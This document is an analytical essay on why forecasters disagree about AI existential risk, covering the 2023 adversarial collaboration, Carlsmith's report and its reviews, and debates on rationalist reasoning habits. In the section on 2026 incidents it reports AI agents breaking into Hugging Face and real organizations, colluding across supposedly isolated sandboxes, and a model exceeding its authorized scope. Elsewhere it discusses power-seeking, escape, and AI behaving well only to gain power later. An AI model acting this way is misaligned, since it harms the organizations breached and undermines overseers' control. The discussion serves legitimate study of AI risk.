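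| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined probability for the finding is about 22%. The disagreement D is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a finding and 0.401 without one, so

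VOD = 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) ≈ 0.026,

which is about 5% of the present disagreement. On the simpler measure of percentage points, the gap would shrink by about one.

If METR found the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The gap would narrow only if 2030 arrived without such a finding and Yael relaxed a little. Yael doesn't expect it to narrow on average. Using Yael's own 31.5% chance of a finding, the average future gap is still 22.7 points, as the rule of expected belief requires, while using Blake's 15% it is 20.9. So an average narrowing depends on Blake being at least partly right about what AI will be able to do.

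Scores can be higher than this even when people disagree strongly. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove about 99% of their disagreement. Participants in the 2023 study looked hard for a crux like that and didn't find one.

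### The 2023 study

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters had ended its 2022 tournament far apart on AI. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. It also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and many had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

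The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

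| Risk of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average skeptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average concerned participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one made a change only to correct a typing error. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the study in 2025, which Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

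The groups also wanted to know different things. The table gives the value of several questions, all due to resolve by about 2030, as a share of what an oracle would be worth to the same person. (Alignment researchers study how to make AI pursue the goals that people intend.)

| Question | Median concerned participant | Median skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
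| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will METR or a similar group find the dangerous abilities? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Will the American economy grow by an average of 4% a year or more? | 0.00% | 0.00% |

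The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be sensible, since a superforecaster who learns in 2030 that her colleagues have become much more worried can infer that something important has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think this inference explains the result better than conformity does, but they could not separate the two explanations. Either way, the question is a poor crux for settling a dispute, because nobody looks at the evidence first if every member of a group waits for the others to change their minds, and the other side may not trust that group anyway. The question about alignment researchers was the most divergent of those due by 2030, because seven of the nine skeptics who answered it would not change their estimates at all.

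Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing from faster American growth, from a law requiring tests of AI before release, or from AI becoming a partisan issue. If there were explosive growth, with the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their estimates. The eight thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI.

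### The capabilities crux after the incidents of 2026

It is now easier to imagine resolving the question about dangerous abilities, because AI agents have acted outside their authorized limits in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real organizations, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

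These incidents are evidence about one part of the crux, since the agents gained access to computers they had no permission to use. They are weaker evidence about the other two parts, because a malicious package on 15 systems is not a copy of the model that wrote it, and breaking into a company is different from surviving an attempt at deactivation. The wording also leaves room for argument about what would count as escape, which could range from starting spare copies whenever someone shuts one down to the much harder task of running secretly on other people's secure computing clusters.

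A positive answer requires METR or a similar group to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. An investigation of how agents behaved in one attack does not amount to that conclusion, so the incidents do not settle the question. But they are a good reason to think a positive answer more likely than it seemed in 2023, when the median skeptic gave it a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

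Suppose the incidents led both Blake and Yael to put the chance of such a finding at 60%, without changing what they thought it would mean. Yael's estimate of the risk would rise from 22.9% to 0.6 × 30.5% + 0.4 × 19.4%, or about 26%. Blake's would stay at about 0.21%, so the gap between them would grow by about three percentage points. The median skeptic, who put the risk at 1% after a finding and 0.1% without one, would react more than Blake. With a 60% chance of a finding, the skeptic's estimate would be about 0.64%, which is more than six times the original but still far below 20%.

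Some participants might not react to the incidents as these numbers imply. One skeptic said in 2023 that models might have the abilities in only a very weak form, and that a positive answer would lead people to work harder on safeguards. Two concerned participants said they would be less worried, partly because good tests would have revealed the danger in time. Someone who thinks this way could be reassured that people discovered the Hugging Face attack, or alarmed that they discovered it only after the break-in.

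Outsiders can't tell whether any of the 22 have changed their estimates since the incidents. The report gives them aliases, so nobody else can match a later public statement to a forecast from 2023. The institute's larger panel doesn't help either, because its members last answered in April and May 2026, before the attack. Asking the original participants again would allow a rare comparison between what people said would change their minds and what actually changed them.

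Another of the skeptics' cruxes shows how much can depend on wording. The crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. Shelving a model is not disabling it, and a model can exceed its authorized scope without seeking power, so this event probably doesn't count. A skeptic could still have had this kind of event in mind when choosing the crux.

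### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on the distant future. A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a steep fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%.

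| When the first of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Both groups also thought AI would probably be able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic didn't expect this until 2450. Skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and people might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

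The near agreement is easy to exaggerate. It covers harms well short of extinction, the two groups may have had different harms in mind, and people have had no practice at forecasting a thousand years ahead. On the chance that AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. The result still corrects a common impression, because these skeptics did not think AI was safe. One said that a 1% risk is high, and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most people.

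### Why the groups did not converge

The study is fairly good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the participants hadn't engaged properly with one another. They spent far longer on the question than most people who argue about it, and each side could summarize the other's main arguments fairly accurately. A few months together in person might have achieved more, and the study had no comparison group that talked less. But if ignorance of the arguments had been the main obstacle, 80 hours of work should have moved the skeptics by more than 0.02 percentage points.

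Another explanation is that 2030 is too early. Skeptics who expect AI to become dangerous in two hundred years will not learn much from the next seven. Their low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. These limits explain why the skeptics' cruxes were weak, but not why the two groups started so far apart.

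Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap to deeper differences in outlook. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The two groups also differed on how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups' cruxes fit this account. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment came to agree on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, and the median skeptic would not change theirs. The skeptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI that influences an election on its own.

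*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, helps describe such differences more exactly by sorting each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under this scheme, the participants' main disagreements seem to have been causal. They accepted the same definition of catastrophe, and most thought even a small chance of it was serious, but they disagreed about what powerful AI would lead to.

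A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study drew a harsher conclusion, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.
2. An argument good enough to be an exception should persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record.
3. The skeptics were such people, and the argument for a high risk from AI hardly moved them.
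4. Those who make the argument have a motive to believe it, since if they are right, their work is among the most important in history.
5. So the argument is probably not good enough to be an exception.

The second premise is the weakest. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and they did worse than experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Another reader thought the concerned group's long arguments resulted from its position. Anyone who says the future will break with history has to explain why, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened.

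The number of steps in an argument also depends on where it begins. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Counting steps alone can't justify lowering the estimated probabilities of both extinction and survival.

The fourth premise may be true, but the study can't measure its effect. Superforecasters have motives too, since many built their reputations on caution about dramatic change. A better test, suggested by a third reader, is whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, that would look like special pleading. The institute has said it would like to study this, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

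Different starting points and different trust in theory fit the evidence best of these explanations because they predict which cruxes each side would choose, though they don't show which side is right.

### What a weak crux says about a reasoner

The study complicates the idea that good reasoners name their cruxes. Participants looked for cruxes for eight weeks, with professional help, and most of what they found would hardly change their estimates. Half of the concerned participants had no question worth more than about 5% of what an oracle would be worth, and half of the skeptics had none worth more than about 10%. The usual argument for naming cruxes is that someone who can't name any evidence that would change her mind isn't responding to evidence. But for many careful people, there may be no event in the next few years that would change their estimates much.

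An observer who is impressed by dramatic cruxes will therefore reward the wrong people. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% says she would move to 5% if an AI damaged a power station, and gives that event a 30% chance. Her numbers break the rule of expected belief, because a 30% chance of moving to 5% implies a current risk of at least 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%. A participant who said that little would change her estimate would sound less open to evidence, but might be reporting her beliefs more accurately.

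The same answer can also be an excuse, because someone who doesn't want to be wrong can say that no near-term evidence is relevant, and then nobody can test her view for decades. One way to check is to ask which very unlikely events would change her mind. Rosenberg and colleagues call these "red flags" and "green flags". For example, two AI disasters with growing numbers of deaths would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, though the median skeptic gave them only about a 0.2% chance. Such events make weak cruxes because people hardly expect them, but a person who can name some has at least said what would prove her badly wrong.

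Asking for cruxes on narrower claims is also reasonable. Blake and Yael may learn little about extinction by 2030, but they gave different probabilities for what METR will find, which events can settle. When most of the study's questions resolve, the results will show which group understood AI in the 2020s better. The institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in the group's estimates for 2100.

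### Help from language models

Finding cruxes takes a lot of work, and language models could do some of it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried this on a dispute in psychology. People tend to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that group is also a minority in their own community.

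The researchers used language models to extract each camp's claims, identify where they conflicted and draft possible experiments. People from both camps then refined the drafts into two experiments and published their plans in advance. Participants did overestimate more when the group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses. The researchers did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the language models may have made little difference. They suggest that such a tool could make collaboration easier and serve as an impartial observer.

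A language model could do the same clerical work in a dispute about AI risk, by comparing hundreds of pages of argument or checking whether someone's conditional forecasts are consistent. Its impartiality would be harder to accept, because AI companies train these models and have a stake in the answer. The larger obstacle is that people who disagree about AI risk have to wait for events to test their views, whereas the psychologists could run their experiment within the project. The participants in the 2023 study already had about 250 ideas for cruxes, and a longer list would help only if it included an event that both sides would find informative and that had a reasonable chance of happening soon.

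## Answering the strongest objections

People who can't find an event that would settle their dispute can still answer each other's arguments. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody is entitled to a confident opinion without doing so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who doesn't know the best reasons against her opinion can't answer them.
2. Someone who can't answer them has no grounds for preferring her opinion to the opposite one.
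3. People who reject a view seldom present the reasons for it at full strength.
4. So she should learn those reasons from people who believe them, and then answer them.

The second premise is too strong for most of what people believe. A patient can have good grounds for trusting a vaccine without knowing any arguments against it, because she can rely on doctors who do know them. Mill allowed for this, but thought such a person was following an authority instead of judging for herself. People who publish their own estimates of AI risk claim to be judging for themselves, and the experts they might follow disagree with one another.

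Someone who meets Mill's standard restates an opponent's view, improves it, answers it, and concedes whatever she can't answer. Suppose a skeptic says that people will simply switch off a dangerous AI. A worried researcher restates this well if the skeptic accepts her version. She improves it if she adds that a dangerous AI would probably cause small accidents first, which would put people on guard. She answers it if she explains how an AI could avoid causing such accidents, and she concedes something if she admits that she doesn't know how likely an AI is to avoid them.

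### The ideological Turing test

Restating is the easiest of these to test. The economist Paul Krugman once said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) by proposing an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Voters who were only guessing would pick the impostor about one time in six.

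Caplan called passing the test a sign of objectivity and wisdom, and quoted Mill's remark that "he who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that". He also thought a view is less likely to be correct if people who can explain it accurately still reject it. By that reasoning, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study counts against both sides' views, since each side could summarize the other's arguments and neither was persuaded.

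Someone can pass an ideological Turing test without being able to answer the view she imitates, or fail it despite understanding that view. When Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write as a liberal, more readers judged the attempt a failure than a success. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to readers knowing who he was and partly to his leaving out the aggressive rhetoric they expected. People with minority views may also have an advantage, because they hear the majority's views all the time. A researcher who worries about AI has probably heard "it's only a program" for years and could repeat it convincingly. A skeptic would have to learn technical vocabulary to pass as that researcher, but might learn little else.

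### Considering the opposite

Thinking about the other side can also correct a person's own reasoning. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments, one where people judged new evidence on a disputed social issue and one where they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more obvious. For the social issue, this meant asking themselves whether a study would have seemed as good if its results had favored the other side.

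In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair did. A reader who dismisses METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, could apply this by asking whether she would have found the same faults if the tools had sped them up. But two experiments by one team are modest support for a general remedy. The experiment on hindsight bias in neuropsychologists is related evidence, though it used a different task.

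### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review the report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Twelve of them let Open Philanthropy publish their comments.

| Reviewer | Estimated risk | One of the main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Society will respond incompetently, even if the technical problem is not that hard |
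| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Powerful AI will come sooner, perhaps without useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | The report should focus on what a good outcome requires |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Well-behaved AI might keep misbehaving AI in check |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | People's biases will affect which systems they use |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | AI is less likely to cause very costly failures |
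| David Wallace | 2% | Powerful AI will take longer |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early warnings will prevent the worst failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | People can probably correct failures as they happen |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | An AI with flawed goals need not seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | The report neglects the link with human misuse of AI |
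| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | The report gives too little argument that AI would seek power |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Nearly all of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from two steps. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe AI would be much harder to build than dangerous AI that still looks attractive to use, and a 0.5% chance that AI which had done great damage would go on to take power permanently. Carlsmith gave each a 40% chance. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's numbers for those two steps and kept his own for the other four, his estimate would have been about 0.7%.

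Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers to summarize the argument before criticizing it. Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel's summary was basically what he had meant. Garfinkel also suggested a simpler description of the problem, that developers may need to build AI that can work out how to seize power but chooses not to. Carlsmith liked this description but rejected the definition that came with it, because it would have included systems that write plans but never act on them.

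Garfinkel's main objection was to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power, because power helps it achieve the goal. Carlsmith had inferred from this that an AI that misbehaves in pursuit of flawed goals will probably seek power too. Garfinkel imagined an AI trained to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the AI learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it walks through fire exits but remains peaceful, so it misbehaves without seeking power. Carlsmith conceded that he needed to be clearer on this point, and that it might be better to ask directly whether an AI would seek power.

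Carlsmith had a better answer to another of Garfinkel's points. Garfinkel doubted that training could accidentally produce an AI able to conquer the world, since people would have to keep rewarding increasingly terrible behavior. Carlsmith was more worried that people would reward an AI that was behaving well only to gain power later. This answers the objection as Garfinkel put it but doesn't show that such an AI is likely. Carlsmith also agreed that training might make AI reliably averse to seizing power, and admitted he didn't fully understand why some people were so pessimistic about this.

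Thorstad pressed the objection about power in 2023, pointing out that even a toddler or a toad could achieve more of its goals with more power, but that it doesn't follow that either would try to overthrow humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examined the leading defenses of instrumental convergence and concluded that none supports a version strong enough for the argument to work.

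Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low, and in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he blamed the multiple-stage fallacy. Putting every step at 50% gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and about 69% with six.

His remedy was to divide survival into steps as well. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then imply only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. If it had a one-in-three chance of surviving without them, its overall chance would be

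0.225 + 0.775 × 1/3 ≈ 48%.

He also argued that some predictions really do have many parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

The two men came closest to agreeing on whether a smaller disaster would lead people to act. Soares expected people not to learn from it, just as he thought they were failing to learn from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments would impose drastic restrictions. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but doubted that an AI could do that much harm without being able to do more. Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising one of his numbers for a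 similar reason.

Soares was less successful at restating Carlsmith's view. He made several guesses about why Carlsmith was more hopeful, then supposed that Carlsmith was thinking about the subject in a way Soares found foreign. Carlsmith's explanation was simpler. He said he gave more weight to hopeful answers on many separate questions.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

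In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for the general public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI goals nobody chose, that an AI far more capable than people would pursue those goals at humanity's expense, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but did not stop them from inventing contraception.

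The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a short review that evolution was not trying to make people pursue reproduction in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to make AI behave well in them. Soares had already considered nearly the same objection in his comments on Carlsmith's report. He granted that evolution might have succeeded if it had watched for stray goals and designed training to prevent them. But he thought that doing the same for AI would take time and a very good understanding of its inner workings, and that the results would have to last after training ended. The book similarly argues that people can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

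This is a real answer to the point about foresight, but it doesn't establish how different the last harmless AI will be from the first dangerous one. Carlsmith had argued that developers would release AI gradually and learn from its mistakes, so there might be no single moment when everything depends on an untested method. MacAskill's objection is also incomplete, because developers who could do better than evolution may not take the time to do so if they are racing one another.

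The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk at about 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, 30% that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and 80% that it is able to kill everyone:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by someone much more confident of the danger, accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy, as Soares had accused Carlsmith. The charge is plausible here because if ordinary training failed, the problem would probably be hard, so better methods would be more likely to fail too. Raising the third and fourth numbers to 60% would triple the result to about 8%. But the charge alone doesn't show that 60% is right. It also doesn't support near-certainty of disaster, which would require explaining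 why each hopeful possibility is so unlikely.

### Who changes their mind after hearing the arguments

If people who already know a subject have considered the main arguments, hearing them again should change their minds less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for about 13 more. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

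| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) The four groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. But only two people caused the drop in the experts' average, and everyone had chosen to attend. There was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The organizers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who found it eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before.

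Kestin and Soares report that 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them. They give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the hypothesis that best fits those figures over the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that estimates rose, but not that they became more accurate. A good argument and a merely persuasive one could produce the same pattern, with newcomers moving most because they didn't yet know the objections.

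*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on whether conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect did not clearly depend on how many counterarguments people remembered hearing. The suggested explanation is that people usually come across generic objections, while the AI gave detailed evidence against each person's particular belief. Someone may therefore have heard many objections to her view and still not know the best one.

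### Which objections deserve an answer

Someone who picks the strongest objection to her own argument can pick one she can answer. Her opponents are better placed to choose, but they may not agree with each other. Garfinkel and Thorstad doubted that AI would seek power, while Soares and Kokotajlo worried that multiplying so many steps had made Carlsmith's estimate too low. A fair procedure is to let informed critics on each side choose their own objections, and to publish these with the replies. Someone still has to choose the critics, and Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, chose his. But the critics' estimates were so far apart that it can't have picked only people who agreed with him.

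Popular objections can be weak, and answering them takes time. One reader of Caplan's post argued that nobody needs to find the error in a proof that one equals five. Another replied that he used to reject conservative and libertarian arguments this way, because their conclusions seemed obviously wrong, and changed his views only after he stopped. A common objection to AI risk is that the most intelligent people seldom run the world. Someone who has answered this carefully in public can reasonably refer people to that answer until somebody offers a better version of the objection. She should spend more time on it if she is trying to persuade voters, many of whom may believe it.

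A fluent answer can also persuade people more than it should. In the Good Judgment Project's experiment, raters gave higher marks to longer justifications. At Harvard, people who had known little about AI risk gained the most confidence in their estimates after about an hour. A quick, polished reply may show only that the speaker has heard the objection many times. One way to check is to ask what the objection has changed in her argument, or what she still can't answer. Carlsmith's concession about the fire exits might have looked like a defeat in a live debate, but readers could use it to see which step of his argument needed more support.

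## Rigor as a group style

Carlsmith's concession about the fire exits helped his readers. But readers on forums such as LessWrong admire people who concede points, so a writer there can also concede something trivial to seem fair. Similarly, several other habits of people who write about AI risk may be signs of careful thought, or only of time spent among people who write that way.

### The habits and their stated purposes

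Many LessWrong posts open with an *epistemic status*, a note about how confident the writer is or how much work went into the post. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who labels his own pages by confidence, credits the idea to a blogger known as Muflax. The best notes give readers information they could not otherwise know. For example, one post about a technology blogger opens with a note that its author has followed him for about five years. A note that reads only "exploratory" is much less helpful.

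Writers on these forums also state their beliefs as numerical probabilities, or *credences*. They name their cruxes, offer to bet on their claims, and say they have "updated" when evidence changes a probability. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a guide for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asked writers to say how sure they were of each major claim and what kind of support they had for it, because he thought readers want to know how far an analysis should change their own views. The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the best-known defense of betting in 2012, after Nate Silver offered a television host a bet on the presidential election. Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit" because people who make claims they don't believe can expect to lose money.

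### The charge

Critics suspect that these habits now serve another purpose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The habits are easy to imitate.
2. Members of the community reward people who have them.
3. Members mark down outsiders who reason well but write differently.
4. So the habits measure who belongs to the community, not who reasons well.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the fullest academic account of how the community rewards its own ways of thinking. They describe people who worry about the gravest risks from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine how this community maintains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who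 joins a campus group, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Such a student may learn what good reasoning looks like from the same people who advise her on her career.

The prize competitions show how a reward can favor a style even when it invites dissent. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI. It published its probabilities so that critics could try to move them. This was unusually open to criticism, but a critic who thought such probabilities were meaningless had nothing to aim at. (The fund collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's company that November.)

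Other critics focus on what the community lacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and so escaped academia's drawbacks, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected on his blog to the community's reliance on reports and forum posts that have not been peer reviewed. His comments on Carlsmith's report illustrate this concern, since he thought the report gave too little argument for a step to which it attached a precise number.

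The evidence that members underrate good outsiders is mostly anecdotal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of AI forecasting did not want to give a probability for artificial general intelligence, but decided that naming a number was the only way to join the conversation. The critic then put the chance of its arriving within ten years at well under 0.05%, while insisting that such guesses have very little value. If this account is right, readers required a number that told them almost nothing. In a milder case, someone posted the opening of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, and a reader complained that it had large blocks of text and that the main point was hard to find. That may be good advice, but it also suggests that these readers may stop reading a paper in ordinary academic form before they reach its argument.

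People can reason well without putting numbers on their forecasts. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2018) examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, whose writers used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The researchers could translate 2,013 of these into probabilities, and those forecasts were very well calibrated, if somewhat underconfident. A reader who dismissed them for lacking numbers would have ignored good forecasts. But nobody could score the other 1,609 this way, which is a point in favor of numbers.

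Outsiders can judge by style too. A technology blogger dismissed LessWrong readers' grades of Kurzweil's predictions partly because, he said, popular comments on such forums are often obviously wrong. His example was a comment on why so few cars have six doors. Other readers found the comment. It had only five upvotes, and it argued that extra doors cost money, make a car less safe in a crash, and appeal to few buyers. That argument may be wrong, but not obviously so, and one comment is very weak evidence about the people who graded Kurzweil.

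### Replies to the charge

Every field has a culture. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term "epistemic culture" by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, and her work doesn't imply that physicists are wrong about particles. Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the culture of AI safety is crucial to evaluating its claims. Understanding the culture can help, for example by suggesting which objections members seldom hear, but someone still has to examine the claims themselves.

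A professional forecaster who answered the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that judgmental forecasting didn't come from LessWrong. Tetlock began collecting experts' probabilities in the 1980s, when Yudkowsky was a child. There is also evidence that numbers are useful. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from tournaments that Tetlock helped run to the few levels that ordinary phrases like "probably" can distinguish. This made the forecasts less accurate, so the numbers contained information that the phrases would have lost.

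The charge also overlooks that a habit can show both that someone belongs to a group and that she reasons well. A stethoscope, for example, suggests both that someone works in a hospital and that she knows some medicine. The habit is no evidence of good reasoning only if it is about as common among the community's poor reasoners as among its good ones, which depends on how hard it is for each to keep up.

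### Costly and cheap signs

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that employers could learn something from a degree even if students learned nothing useful while earning it. The degree only has to be harder for less able people to get. Applied to reasoners, a sign separates the good from the poor when

cost to a good reasoner < benefit of showing the sign < cost to a poor reasoner.

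Vocabulary fails this test because anyone can write "I've updated" in a second. The table compares vocabulary with signs that are harder to fake.

| Sign | Cost to a good reasoner | Cost to a poor reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "crux" and "update" | Almost none | Almost none |
| A probability with no date or definition | Almost none | Almost none |
| A dated forecast that others can score | Some risk of looking wrong | A larger risk of looking wrong |
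| A series of public bets | Some losses, but a profit on average | A loss on average |
| Admitting an error that weakens one's main conclusion | Some embarrassment, but rarely | More embarrassment, and often |

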